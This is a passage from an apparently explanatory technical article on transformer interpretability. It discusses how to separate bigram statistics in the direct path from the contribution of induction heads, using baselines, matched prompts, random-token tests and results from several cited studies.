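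Suppose the current token is "New" and the candidates for the next token are "York" and "Haven". Text A mentioned New York earlier, and text B mentioned New Haven. In this example, the MLP layers respond only to the current token. These invented figures give each part's contribution to the logit of "York" minus the logit of "Haven".

| Part of the model | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 1.0 | 1.0 |
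| MLP layers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Induction head | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Total | 7.0 | −1.0 |

In the training text, "York" follows "New" 20 times as often as "Haven" does, a log ratio of 3.0. Suppose the model's average output after "New" has the same ratio, and that "York" is 7.4 times as common as "Haven" overall, a log ratio of 2.0. Subtracting each baseline from the totals gives:

| Baseline | Value | Left over in A | Head's share in A | Left over in B |
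|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all logits zero) | 0 | 7.0 | 57% | −1.0 |
| Unigram frequencies | 2.0 | 5.0 | 80% | −3.0 |
| Direct-path matrix | 1.0 | 6.0 | 67% | −2.0 |
| Corpus bigram table | 3.0 | 4.0 | 100% | −4.0 |
| Average output after "New" | 3.0 | 4.0 | 100% | −4.0 |

The head contributes 4.0 in text A with every baseline, but its share of what is left after removing the baseline ranges from 57% to 100%. With the uniform baseline, word frequencies and bigrams are counted as effects of context, and the unigram baseline removes only the word frequencies. The direct-path baseline leaves 6.0 in text A, of which 2.0 comes from MLP layers that would contribute the same amount in any context.

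In text B, the same mistake makes context look less important than it is. The head moved the difference by −4.0, but subtracting the direct path leaves only −2.0. Subtracting W_E W_U alone therefore overstates context when context and bigrams agree, and understates it when they conflict. They agree more often, since text usually continues with one of a word's common successors. The error could be large in real models, because bigram subnetworks matched bigram surprisal much better than the direct path did.

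The last two baselines differ when a model has learned its bigrams badly. If the MLP layers contributed only 1.5, the total in text A would be 6.5, and subtracting the corpus table would leave 3.5. This would understate the head's contribution by 0.5, because the model failed to learn how often "York" follows "New". The average output avoids this problem, so it is the best baseline for measuring what context changed. But estimating it requires many contexts that end in the same token, and rare tokens have few.

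The choice also affects how much context seems to improve the prediction. If "York" and "Haven" are the only candidates, and each text continues with the name it mentioned earlier, the full model improves on each baseline's surprisal by these amounts:

| Baseline | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.69 nats | 0.38 nats |
| Unigram frequencies | 0.13 nats | 1.81 nats |
| Direct-path matrix | 0.31 nats | 1.00 nats |
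| Corpus bigram table or average output | 0.05 nats | 2.73 nats |

Context seems to help more in text A than in text B when measured against the uniform baseline, but over 50 times as much in text B as in text A when measured against the bigram table. In text B, the head overrides a wrong prediction to which the table assigns high probability.

No baseline completely separates the effects of context from bigram statistics, because a contextual head's attention can itself depend on bigram statistics. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in one-layer models copy earlier tokens, attending mainly to those that could plausibly come next. The output of such a head depends on both the earlier token and stored information about which token pairs are plausible.

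### Comparing matched prompts

You can also compare two prompts that end in the same token but have different earlier text. The direct path gives both prompts the same scores, apart from the normalization scale, so it can't explain a difference between their predictions.

Chen and colleagues also used their name-completion task to study how GPT-2 small suppresses a repeated name. After "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the correct answer is "Alice". Earlier research had found heads that attend to the second "Bob" and suppress that name. But when Chen and colleagues traced credit back through the whole model, the second "Bob" received positive credit for predicting "Bob" over "Alice", which made up 7.3% of the prompt's total positive credit.

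A control using sentences with three different names explains this result. The name in the same place received 23.9% when it was the target and 8.7% when another name was. A name normally raises its own score because the model copies it, and the difference of 15.2 points measures that copying. The repeated "Bob" was 16.6 points below the control, so suppression had removed slightly more than the whole copying effect. Comparing the credit with zero instead of the control would have hidden the suppression.

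Matched prompts can also hide parts of a circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues studied a task in which the model must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, even though the model needs it.

### Repeated random tokens

Another approach is to use text for which bigram statistics are useless. Elhage and colleagues drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the resulting sequence three times. Every next token in the first pass is equally likely, so the direct path's average contribution to the correct one, measured from the average logit, is

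(1/V) Σ_b e · (u_b − ū) / σ = 0,

because ū is the average of the unembedding vectors u_b. This holds for every current token. Bigram preferences do still affect the loss. Any departure from uniform probabilities makes the expected loss on the first pass worse than log V. On later passes, an induction head also has to outweigh whatever wrong successor the bigrams favor.

When the random sequence repeated, the induction heads in the two-layer model attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. This is strong evidence that they apply a general rule, since they could not have memorized pairs that appear only in a random sequence.

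Only part of the fall in loss on such text can be credited to induction, because copying heads can raise the scores of earlier tokens without tracking their order. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. Suppose the random sequence has 50 different tokens. Without any induction, a model that spread its probability evenly over them would have a loss of log 50, or 3.9 nats. Only the fall from 3.9 towards zero would require knowing the order. Shuffling the repeated part would separate the two effects, since it keeps the same tokens but breaks the sequence.

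The test also measures what a head can do, not how much it helps on ordinary text. In text A above, the head has a large effect on the logits but reduces the loss by only 0.05 nats, because the bigrams already predict "York".

### Mixing global and in-context bigrams

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, designed a task that needs both kinds of prediction. The tokens are 65 characters, and most of them follow bigram probabilities counted in a small Shakespeare dataset. But each sequence also has a few "trigger" characters, and each trigger is always followed by the same output character throughout that sequence. The output character is usually drawn uniformly at random for each sequence. If the trigger is "a" and its output is "q", every "a" in that sequence is immediately followed by "q".

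No fixed bigram table can predict these outputs more than 1 time in 65, or about 1.5%. From a trigger's second occurrence onward, the answer is in the context. Bietti and colleagues measured accuracy on those later occurrences:

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best fixed bigram table (calculated) | 1.5% |
| One-layer transformer | About 55% |
| Two-layer transformer, triggers vary between sequences | 95% |
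| Two-layer transformer, same triggers in every sequence | Over 99% |

The one-layer result is a better baseline for the induction head than the bigram table is, because much of the improvement over 1.5% evidently doesn't require a two-layer circuit.

Bietti and colleagues also tracked two losses. The global loss is the average surprisal after characters that aren't triggers, and it can't fall much below the entropy of the Shakespeare bigrams. The in-context loss is the average surprisal after triggers, starting with their second occurrence, and it can fall to zero. The global loss dropped quickly early in training, while the in-context loss took longer to fall because the attention patterns were slow to form.

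To find out where the model stored each kind of bigram, they used a simpler two-layer model with one linear layer, W_F, after the second attention layer. In the row-vector convention, its intended contents satisfy

e_a W_F u_b ≈ log P(b | a).

The predictions from W_F alone approached the global bigram distribution early in training. An induction head in the attention layers handled the in-context bigrams.

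However, this model couldn't have stored bigrams in W_E W_U. Bietti and colleagues froze both embedding matrices at random values, so at their width of 128 each direct-path entry was a fixed random number, typically about 0.09 in size. The experiment clearly separates bigrams from induction, but it doesn't show where a model with trainable embeddings would store them.

The separation also weakened later in training, as the measurements of W_F and of the induction head's output matrix both moved away from their intended values. Bietti and colleagues suggest that W_F had begun to use the induction head's output, which is part of its input, to select between the two kinds of prediction. If so, the layer that held the baseline had become partly contextual.

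Their choice of output characters matters for the same reason. When they drew the training outputs from the global bigram distribution, the model did worse on outputs that were rare under that distribution. When they drew them uniformly, the model did well on both common and rare outputs. If the context mostly agrees with the bigrams, training puts less pressure on the model to learn a general contextual mechanism.

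Wang and Sato (2024), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, wrote down how the two kinds of prediction add up in a similar model. They built the weights by hand and stored the bigrams in an MLP. If the current token is q, and v followed q earlier in the text, then

logit of v = α + log P(v | q),

where α is the induction head's attention to the earlier v, and is at most 1. That is small compared with typical bigram differences. If v follows q 1% of the time in the training data and a rival u follows it 10% of the time, the bigrams favor u by log 10, or 2.3. The head can't overcome this even with perfect attention. With its output multiplied by a strength λ, v beats a rival that isn't in the context when

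λα > log [P(u | q) / P(v | q)].

A head of strength 4 would succeed here if at least 58% of its attention went to v.

Whether bigram statistics suppress or promote a token depends on the baseline, since the softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. Wang and Sato remark that global knowledge in their model only ever suppresses tokens, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. That is suppression measured from zero. A uniform guess over 65 tokens gives each a log-probability of −4.17. A token with a bigram probability of 10% has −2.30, which is 1.87 higher, so you could equally say that the bigrams promote it.

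### Proving that the direct path is negligible

Sometimes the direct path doesn't help with a task but may interfere with the circuit that performs it. Gross and colleagues trained models to output the largest of four numbers, which the models do using a single attention head. They proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy, and any valid bound has to allow for the direct path's worst possible effect.

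Let m be the largest number, b a wrong answer and q the last number in the input. If the head favors m over b by some margin, the direct path can change the answer only if entry (q, b) exceeds entry (q, m) by more than that margin. Checking every combination of m, b and q takes time. The shorter proofs use the worst value over all q instead:

worst effect = max over q of [entry (q, b) − entry (q, m)].

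They then compare this single number with the head's margin. The guarantee is still valid, but it can be too pessimistic because the worst q for the direct path may not be the worst q for the head.

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Separate the paths, check cases within each | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use worst cases for more of the calculation | 70.2% | 2 million |
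| Also approximate the direct path by a low-rank matrix | 63.3% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

These are averages over 151 models, with operation counts rounded to powers of two. The last row reflects the cruder bound's assumption that small approximation errors combine in the worst possible way, not any harm done by the direct path. The models still get 99.92% of inputs right.

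Gross and colleagues also found that replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row barely changed the bounds. In these models, the direct path acts almost like a fixed bias. In a language model, the rows vary much more, and large entries that hardly ever matter, like the one for "utions" after "IN", would dominate a worst-case bound.

### Giving the model a separate bigram table

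Another option is to build the baseline into the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Storing thousands of bigrams would use up a large share of the nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues added a dense V by V table so that the attention and MLP layers don't have to memorize bigram frequencies. The current token's row goes straight into the final logits. With their vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. They compared models with and without the table and report that it improves the loss.

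This table does what people often imagine W_E W_U does. Each entry can take any value, so changing one doesn't affect the others, and no layer takes the table as input. The paper describes the entries as prior log-probabilities over bigrams. But if the table trains together with the other weights, its entries need not equal log P(b | a). As shown earlier, training moves a freely adjustable entry to the value that makes the model's average output correct, and that value depends on what the other paths contribute. The models also have untied embedding and unembedding matrices, so they still have an ordinary direct path.

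To find circuits, Gao and colleagues used 20 tasks that each offer two possible completions. In one, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark, and the paired prompts differ only in the opening mark. Both prompts end in the same token, so the bigram table favors the same answer in both. If it adds 1.5 to the logit difference for the correct answer in one prompt, it subtracts 1.5 in the other, so its average contribution is zero and the model needs context to solve the task.

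They then removed as many parts of the layers as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15 nats. The complete circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An MLP layer detects the opening quotation mark and its type, and an attention head ten layers later copies the type to the end of the string. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

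The removable parts were all inside attention and MLP layers, so the bigram table and the ordinary direct path seem to have stayed in place throughout. A circuit found this way is sufficient when added to those two paths and to the average activity of everything removed. This claim is more useful than sufficiency alone, but it depends on those paths and averages.

### Building up from bigrams

*Bigram Subnetworks* proposes using such a background deliberately. Removing a circuit from a full model tests whether the model needs it, but can't show that the circuit is sufficient, because the circuit may rely on calculations elsewhere in the model. Testing sufficiency requires adding the circuit to something simple that is already understood.

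Many earlier studies started with an empty network. Chang and Bergen argue that a bigram subnetwork is a better starting point because it gives a sensible prediction for every input and shows how circuits build on one another. For example, you could add an induction circuit and check that the predictions change where a token has appeared before and remain bigram-like elsewhere. Chang and Bergen released their subnetworks for this purpose but left the experiment to future work.

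The result would depend on which bigram subnetwork the test starts from. The subnetworks contain weights from many layers, especially the first MLP layer, so an added circuit could pass the test by using features that these weights compute. It could also fail because the search had switched off a weight that the circuit needs. Repeating the test with several bigram subnetworks would help rule out both problems.

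### When later layers cancel or amplify the direct path

All of these methods treat the parts of a prediction as separate amounts, but later layers take the embedding as input, so their outputs can depend on it. Suppose the direct path adds 4.0 to a logit difference, and a head that attends only to the current token adds −3.0. The model's bigram prediction is then 1.0. If you subtracted only the direct path, the remaining −3.0 would look like the effect of context, even though no earlier token contributed to it.

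The heads and neurons from earlier sections that seem to erase information, including Voita and colleagues' token detectors, are some evidence that this happens. But Elhage and colleagues inferred erasure mainly from the weights, and didn't measure how much of the direct path's contribution disappears. They also warn that these components may delete information only in some contexts.

Using the average output as the baseline solves the problem when the cancellation always happens, since the average includes both the 4.0 and the −3.0. Conditional erasure is harder to handle. Suppose the head adds −4.0 in half of the contexts and nothing in the rest, so the logit difference is either 0 or 4.0. With two candidates, the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to a logit difference of 1.05. Relative to this baseline, context seems to add 2.95 in half of the cases and subtract 1.05 in the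 others. This correctly describes how the prediction changes, but it obscures the simple fact that context sometimes cancels the direct path's contribution.

Later layers can also amplify what earlier ones write. In one of their sparse models, Gao and colleagues found that the third attention layer added to a signal from the second. Removing the third layer's contribution raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of the second layer's output raised the loss by only 0.0007. Over 80% of the third layer's effect therefore came from rescaling the earlier signal. Direct logit attribution would count the two layers' contributions separately. This example concerns a contextual circuit, but a layer could amplify the direct path in the same way.

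When Chen and colleagues trace credit backward, they never divide by less than 80% of the contributions' total absolute size, which limits the extreme percentages that cancellation can cause. In the earlier example with contributions of 5 and −4, they divide by 7.2 instead of 1, which gives shares of 69% and −56%. These shares are easier to work with, but they add up to only 14%, so some of the credit is lost.

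Path patching could measure the cancellation directly. You would swap the current token's embedding first only in the final sum, as before, and then everywhere in the model. If the logits change much less after the second swap, the layers normally cancel part of the direct path, and if they change much more, the layers add to it.
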